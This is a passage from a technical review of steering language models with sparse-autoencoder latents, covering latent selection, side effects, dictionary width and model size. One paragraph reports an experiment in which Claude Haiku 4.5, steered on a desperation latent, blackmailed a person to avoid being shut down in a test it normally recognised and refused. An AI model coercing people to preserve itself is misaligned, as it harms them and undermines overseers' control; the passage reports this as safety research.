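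Jørgensen and Hansen also put more effort into choosing the steering strength, using 15 instructions at a time for each latent, compared with five in AxBench. Like the output filter, their method selects concepts as well as latents, because it keeps the topics that the dictionary represents best. The comparison with LoRA therefore shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it could match LoRA on any requested concept. Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good results from Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of dictionaries, so whether such latents exist at all may depend on the model or the dictionary. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

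Steering several latents together might help if a dictionary has split one feature among them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour were not the best choice for steering it. Latents with directions similar to a linear probe for the behaviour tended to be about equally effective, which suggests steering them together. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, however, dlouapre gained little from steering several latents for the tower instead of one.

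### Two latents for green

The output score tests a latent on a single neutral prompt, but its effect can depend on the question. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) found two latents in a Claude model that both responded to "green" and promoted words for green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

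The two latents fed into different later latents. The effective one fed into latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output the word "green". The other fed into latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from green's code to blue's. It had seemed useless for steering only because the first question didn't involve colour codes.

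They then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents, in each of which only one affected the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. The score is 0 if it always ranks the right latent first, 1 if it always ranks it last, and 0.5 on average for guessing:

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
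| texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| the same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| the same texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

The first score is close to what guessing would give. This is striking because activating texts are the standard basis for labelling latents, although the researchers had chosen groups of similar-looking latents. Later connections helped modestly. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 puts the right latent just below second place on average, while guessing puts it halfway between second and third. With only ten groups, even this improvement is uncertain, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

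They also applied the method to several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, it normally recognised the test and refused. Turning up one of the latents made it blackmail the person, while turning up the others had no effect. That latent was the only one whose connections suggested acting out of desperation rather than discussing it. A latent with a worrying label may therefore have little to do with the worrying behaviour, so a safety test that steers only the wrong latent could be falsely reassuring.

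### One direction, several effects

Researchers usually check a label by steering the latent at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tests a range of strengths, several latents together, and random directions. In it, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that responded to statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They labelled it as an AI disclaimer and steered it while asking the model about itself:

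| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At a strength of 500, the disclaimers disappeared and the model wrote in a contemplative voice about introspection and the nature of thought. Turning up a latent that simply controlled disclaimers should not remove them. However, only 12 of 96 answers at this strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so the model's output was already close to breaking down when the new voice appeared.

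The effect was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where turning down a similar latent reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%. The share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied and free of repetition as normal. The latent's label accurately described the texts that activate it, but did not predict what would replace the disclaimers.

It's unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the 50 highest-ranked latents in the Qwen model and found no other coherent switch, but the text often degraded before the model's style changed. The usual tests for damaged text look for very short answers and repeated words or characters. In their experiments, these tests flagged no problems under some settings, even though the answers had only about a third of their normal variety of words. Ranges of safe steering strengths based on such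 tests are therefore probably too wide.

A latent can also matter even when suppressing it alone has little effect. Three nearly perpendicular latents in the Qwen model concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three damaged these texts, and 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholder codes where ingredients or quantities should have been. Suppressing other sets of three latents with similar geometry produced no such codes in 360 answers. The model seems able to compensate for losing one of these latents as long as the others remain.

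Strongly suppressing the philosophy latent reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, and so did moving the activations equally far in a random direction. The random direction, however, caused the placeholder codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Some loss of quality therefore comes from the size of the change alone, but how the text breaks down depends on the direction.

### Predicting success from the activations

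*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested whether researchers can predict if a steering direction will work, which could help them avoid many failed interventions. It studied directions made from contrasting sets of examples, using six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. It measured how quickly the models' preference for the desired answer grew as steering strength increased.

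The best predictor was a ratio of signal to noise:

|μ|² / (variance of the positive examples + variance of the negative examples)

Here μ is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, and each variance is the total over all dimensions. If the averages are 3 apart and the variances are 4 and 5, the ratio is 3²/(4 + 5) = 1. Concepts whose examples form two well-separated groups are easier to steer. Across models, layers and datasets, the ratio's correlation with steering success was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation in success.

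The study tested what the ratio measures using artificial activations made from overlapping features with known directions. The ratio's correlation was 0.91 with how closely μ matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of other active features, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. This suggests that how accurately the direction is estimated matters more for producing the intended effect than how much the features overlap.

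The result is weaker evidence about side effects, which the study did not measure. Even a perfectly estimated direction can overlap with the reading directions of other features, so steering along it can affect them too. The study also tested directions from labelled examples, not latents, and latents have no two sets of examples to compare. A similar test for latents would have to measure how closely a latent matches the feature it is supposed to represent, but nobody knows that feature's true direction in a real model.

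### How much does better selection fix?

In a rough estimate based on the retest by Arad and colleagues, filtering by output score closed about 82% of the gap between unfiltered latents and LoRA in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and about 32% of the gap between unfiltered latents and prompting. In layer 31, it closed about 43% and 12%. These figures are probably too favourable to filtering, because the filter drops difficult concepts and the judge that scored LoRA and prompting seems to have been stricter.

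Poor selection therefore explains much of why latents did so badly in AxBench, and the original average of 0.165 understates what a well-chosen latent can do. But even selected latents remain far behind prompting, need a separately tuned strength, and are available only for some concepts.

There is much less evidence that selection reduces side effects, because the studies of selection mostly measured whether the intended concept appeared in a usable answer. A latent can pass that test and still have large off-target effects, as the abortion latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did. The closest evidence comes from Duan, who tried to predict side effects before steering. The latents predicted to be clean did somewhat better in three of four models. On present evidence, I expect better selection to prevent many cases where steering fails to produce the intended change, but only a minority of the side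 effects.

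## Does steering become less reliable as dictionaries and models grow?

Researchers can train a larger dictionary for the same model or steer a larger model, but evidence about one is of little use for predicting the effects of the other. A larger dictionary provides different steering directions but doesn't change the model's features or their overlaps. If steering gets worse only because the dictionary grew, increased superposition cannot be the reason. A larger model may have more features, smaller overlaps or clearer concepts. Larger dictionaries seem to make it harder to remove a concept with a few latents, but there is little direct evidence about how they affect steering, and results for larger models conflict.

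### Less of the concept in each latent

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has eleven latents for San Francisco, so anyone steering towards the city must pick one or combine several.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has one feature for bridges in general and one for each of four kinds of bridge, all with perpendicular directions of length 1. A small dictionary has a single latent that matches the general feature. A larger dictionary instead has one latent for each kind, pointing halfway between the general direction and the direction for that kind.

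| Latents steered | Change in "bridge" | Change in the specific kinds |
|---|---|---|
| general latent, strength 10 | 10 | none |
| one split latent, strength 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 for one kind |
| one split latent, strength 14.1 | 10 | 10 for one kind |
| all four split latents, strength 3.5 each | 10 | 2.5 for each kind |

At the same strength, the split latent has 71% as much effect on the general concept and also pushes the model towards one kind of bridge. Increasing the strength restores the general effect but also increases the specific one. This is a disadvantage only if the aim is to steer towards bridges in general, since the split latent is better for steering towards suspension bridges. The features in this model don't overlap, so superposition doesn't cause this.

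Leask and colleagues argue that latents such as the one for Albert Einstein are combinations of concepts. If they are right, turning up one of these latents pushes the model towards every concept it combines.

Splitting causes more trouble when the aim is to remove a concept. Zeroing the latent for suspension bridges removes the general bridge feature from text about suspension bridges, but doesn't affect text about other bridges. Absorption causes a similar problem. In the "short" example, turning up the general latent still adds the "starts with S" direction, but zeroing it changes nothing because it is already inactive on that word. Removal tests are therefore likely to show more harm from wide dictionaries than steering tests would.

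### Removing concepts with wider dictionaries

Most of the evidence about width comes from removal tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven designs of dictionary with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. One of their tests is called spurious correlation removal. They train a classifier to distinguish, say, professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns gender along with profession. They then zero the latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

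(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

With 20 latents removed, most designs scored lower as the dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka dictionaries generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 to a million latents, and scores again fell with width. Scores also fell on a second test, targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing the latents for one class harms detection of that class more than detection of others.

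Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting is the cause. Another possibility is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so the researchers repeated the first test with between 5 and 500 latents. Most designs still did worse at the larger width, although plain ReLU dictionaries improved. Insufficient training could also contribute, because every dictionary in the main comparison trained on 500 million tokens, which left fewer examples per latent in the larger ones.

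The tests may be a bigger problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that when 500 latents were removed, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. With ten latents, scores for spurious correlation removal still fell for two of four dictionaries. Shi and colleagues reported that, on artificial data, this test ranked a dictionary with correct feature directions below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Targeted probe perturbation was also very noisy. With 50 latents, scores from repeated runs on one dictionary averaged 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by about 0.083 to indicate a real difference.

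Chanin recommends against both tests, so the decline with width is weak evidence. The increase in absorption is more convincing because two studies found it with different measures, but absorption concerns when latents activate and doesn't measure the effects of steering them.

A third test in *SAEBench* is closer to steering. It clamps 10 or 20 latents associated with dangerous biology to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the largest drop in accuracy on biology questions among settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%. In the deepest layers tested, Gemma Scope dictionaries of every size scored close to zero, so size made no visible difference there.

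### Steering with wider dictionaries

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) come closest to measuring steering directly, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained two TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M, one with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary dictionary had 16,384 live latents, but the penalty left only 1,699 alive in the other. They sampled 300 live latents from each, kept those with a usable description, and steered each one on three prompts at strength 5. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the described concept. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of cases with the ordinary dictionary and 13.0% with the one that had fewer live latents.

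Much of this difference depends on which latents are counted. All 300 latents from the ordinary dictionary had a usable description, but only 185 from the smaller one did. If the other 115 count as failures, steering with the smaller dictionary succeeds in 72 of 900 cases, or 8.0%, not far above 6.3%.

Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty removes redundant directions that would otherwise cause interference during steering. This seems unlikely, because steering adds one direction to the language model and does not use the dictionary's other latents, so deleting them cannot change the overlaps inside the model. The surviving latents may instead have better directions. They were about as close to perpendicular to one another as the ordinary dictionary's latents, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.042 in the smaller dictionary and 0.043 in the ordinary one. Jedryszek and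 Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

Duan repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment on side effects with dictionaries of about 128,000 latents instead of 32,000. Statistics available before steering still predicted side effects better than activation strength alone did, but the average advantage in rank correlation fell from 0.386 to 0.266. With the larger dictionaries, choosing latents predicted to steer cleanly made their effects more consistent across texts but no longer clearly reduced the number of other latents disturbed.

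These results don't show that side effects became more common. Duan measured side effects as changes in the latents of a second dictionary at a later layer, and that dictionary also grew. The number of latents that change can differ between the two sizes even if the language model responds identically.

Comparisons of width also need several training runs at each size. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested fifteen dictionaries for steering an astronomy model. Three dictionaries with the same width and sparsity, differing only in random seed, recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the target effect. Researchers who train one dictionary per size could easily mistake such variation for an effect of width.

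*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that dictionary width made almost no difference to steering in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Classification accuracy after steering stayed between 64.5% and 64.6% for dictionaries with 4 to 16 times as many latents as dimensions. However, the steering was meant to improve classification rather than strengthen one chosen concept, so it might not have mattered if a concept was split across several latents.

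### Steering several latents together

If a dictionary has split a concept into several latents, steering with all of them together can restore the general effect. In the bridge example, steering with one of the four split latents raises an unwanted specific feature by 10, for a squared change of 100. Steering with all four gives the same general effect but raises each specific feature by only 2.5, for a total squared change of 25. With N such latents, the total squared change is 1/N of what a single latent causes.

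Steering several latents together works only if their directions share the component that produces the intended effect. If eight latents are perpendicular, steering each at strength 5 moves the activation vector by 5√8, or about 14, but splits that movement among eight unrelated directions. That may be why steering several latents for the Eiffel Tower gave little improvement over steering one.

The best results with groups come from removal. Shi and colleagues describe a method called SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues tested on a profession classifier that had also learned gender. An annotator read the latents that influenced the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, 55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B. The table gives accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst:

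| Latents removed | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| random latents, same number | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| latents chosen by the annotator | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| latents chosen by the annotator, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |

The random control shows that removing latents does not help in general. But the annotator knew which correlation was unwanted, and the experiment covered only one pair of professions. The experiment also required removing dozens of latents, which suggests that zeroing a single gender latent would have left much of the gender information in the model.

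Even a well-chosen group of latents may not have the right directions. In the test that moves Paris to Japan while preserving its language, an algorithm learns which latents to change. Chanin measured a score of 0.71 for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a method that learns its own directions as well as which of them to use. That method trained for longer, so the gap may not be due entirely to the dictionary. Still, it suggests that combining latents does not fully make up for directions that don't fit the task.

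### What overlap predicts for wider models

In a larger model, superposition itself can change. When n feature directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to

n/m − 1

Steering that feature with strength a therefore causes a total squared spill of a²(n/m − 1), assuming later layers read each feature along its own direction. The total depends on the number of features per dimension, not on the width alone.

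The table compares a layer as wide as Gemma 2 2B's residual stream with one about seven times wider. As in the earlier estimate for Gemma, the last column assumes that directions are random and that every absent feature has a threshold of 0.5.

| Dimensions | Features per dimension | Total squared spill at strength 1 | Typical overlap | Absent features that cross the threshold at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
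| 2,304 | 10 | 9 | 0.020 | about 2,650 |
| 16,384 | 10 | 9 | 0.007 | about 110 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 99 | 0.008 | about 1,130 |

With ten features per dimension, the total spill is the same in both layers, but the wider layer spreads it over more features, so the individual shifts are smaller and thresholds remove more of them. Even with 100 features per dimension, fewer absent features cross their thresholds in the wider layer than in the narrow one.

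Thresholds don't reduce the spill into features that are already active. If 100 features are active in the narrow layer, the total squared spill into them is about 0.039 at strength 1. With ten features per dimension, the wider layer reaches the same total only when about 710 features are active. A larger model may well represent more about each token, but how many more features are active is unknown.

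The required strength could also change the prediction. If activation vectors in the wider layer are longer in proportion to √m, a push of the same relative size needs a strength of 53 instead of 20. With ten features per dimension and thresholds still at 0.5, about 18,900 absent features would then cross the threshold. If the thresholds grew in proportion to the activations, the number would return to about 110.

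Superposition therefore predicts more total spill at a given steering strength only if the number of features grows faster than the model's width. Side effects could also increase if more features are active at once or if the model needs stronger steering. A larger model does not necessarily meet any of these conditions.

This prediction is hard to test mainly because nobody knows n, the number of true features, for a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) assumes that n exceeds the size of any existing dictionary. That may be right, but a dictionary's size is not an estimate of n, because dictionaries split some features and miss rare ones.

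The number of latents also depends heavily on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Shi and colleagues compare transcoders with VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components. When the number of available components increased eightfold, the number VPD used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. VPD's count isn't a count of features either, but the contrast shows that substituting the number of latents for n in the formula would be misleading.

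### Measurements across model sizes

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect in larger models. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and steered with the difference between activations for refusing and complying answers, not with latents. For a model with x billion parameters, they fitted the peak effect with

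0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The formula has three adjustable numbers and only three data points to fit, so a close fit would be weak evidence about other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the effect of the added vector, which would be a different cause from overlap. They tried every layer but apparently did not search for the best steering strength, so the larger models may only have needed a higher one. They expect steering with latents to follow a similar trend because it also changes the residual stream, but they did not test this.

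*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As model size increased, the number of concepts classed as steerable rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect of steering on the probability of the target word grew about 3.4 times. Both levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. One possible reason for the improvement is that the smallest models represent some of the concepts poorly. These experiments also used steering vectors rather than latents.

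*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found no detectable trend with model size among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. Steering had a statistically significant effect in all five larger models tested (24 to 72 billion parameters). The effect was 22.9 on the study's scale in Gemma 2 27B, 4.5 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.1 in Qwen2.5 72B. Steering therefore still works at this size, but these results don't establish a trend because the models come from different families.

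The choice of concept may explain some of the disagreement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* cites earlier work in which the dataset used to find a direction often explained steering success better than the model did. Refusal could therefore become harder to steer in larger Llama 2 models while many concepts become easier to steer in larger Pythia models.

The earlier comparison of recovery from steering is the clearest one that uses single latents. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself more often than Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. McKenzie and colleagues chose the strength for each latent so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100, which makes it less likely that the 70B model recovered more often only because it was steered more weakly. The 70B model also recovered about as often when they steered it with directions derived from Wikipedia text,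 so recovery does not depend on using latents.

Size is only one possible explanation. None of the Gemma models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, reached 1%, and the Llama models differ in training as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the 70B model at an earlier relative depth than the 8B model (41% of the way through its layers, compared with 59%) and used a dictionary trained on a different layer of the 70B model. Instructing models to return to the topic after drifting had more effect in larger models, and raised the restart rate in Llama 3.3 70B from 7.4% to 31.7%. Larger models may therefore be better at correcting themselves after detecting a problem, which would make steering less reliable even if superposition did not change.

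None of these studies measured how feature overlap changes with model size, and they mostly measured whether steering had the intended effect, not how many other features it changed. They therefore don't directly support superposition as the cause. A better test would steer matched concepts in several models from one family, adjust the strength until the target changes equally in each, and then compare side effects. It would also need to estimate how much features overlap at the steered layer and how far steering moves activations from normal. Without measuring that distance, researchers could mistake the effects of stronger steering for worse interference.

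### Features spread over several layers

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, which could affect steering if they spread features over several layers. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream partly to reduce this problem, called cross-layer superposition, but a dictionary at one point in the stream still misses what later layers add.

Suppose a complete feature has the direction (1, 1). Layers before the dictionary write (1, 0), and layers after it write (0, 1). A later layer reads the feature along (0.5, 0.5), so the complete feature gives a reading of 1. The dictionary learns only (1, 0), so steering with it at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.5. Strength 2 raises the reading to 1 but also doubles the unintended effect on every other feature that overlaps with (1, 0).

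Steering needs this extra strength only if later layers do not respond to the first part of the feature. If they compute (0, 1) from (1, 0), steering at one layer can produce the complete feature without it. If an early layer writes the whole feature, the residual stream carries it forward, and steering at a later layer can affect every subsequent layer that reads it. In both cases, steering cannot affect layers earlier than the one where it is applied.

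Crosscoders provide some evidence that features span multiple layers. Shi and colleagues describe crosscoder latents whose directions have substantial length in most layers and change gradually from one layer to the next. Several layers may form one feature jointly, or an early layer may form it and later layers strengthen it. We can't tell which from the crosscoder latents alone.

Transcoders that write to several layers also leave less of a model's computation unexplained. In an 18-layer model, 61% of the weighted paths from input to output passed only through latents with such a transcoder, compared with 37% for separate transcoders of the same total size. The rest passed through reconstruction errors. Part of this improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so were less likely to include an error. A feature that merely persists across layers would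 make paths shorter with the multi-layer transcoder, because separate transcoders have to learn it again at each layer.

In the earlier experiment with happiness, steering a range of layers worked better than steering one. This could be because the feature is distributed across layers, or because later layers compensate for a push at a single layer. To tell these apart, researchers could learn the feature's directions at every layer from unsteered text, then add the missing later parts while holding the model's own response to the first push fixed. If the target then responds fully at a lower strength, the single-layer direction was incomplete. No one seems to have published this comparison across models of different depths, so it is unknown whether cross-layer superposition makes steering less reliable as models grow.
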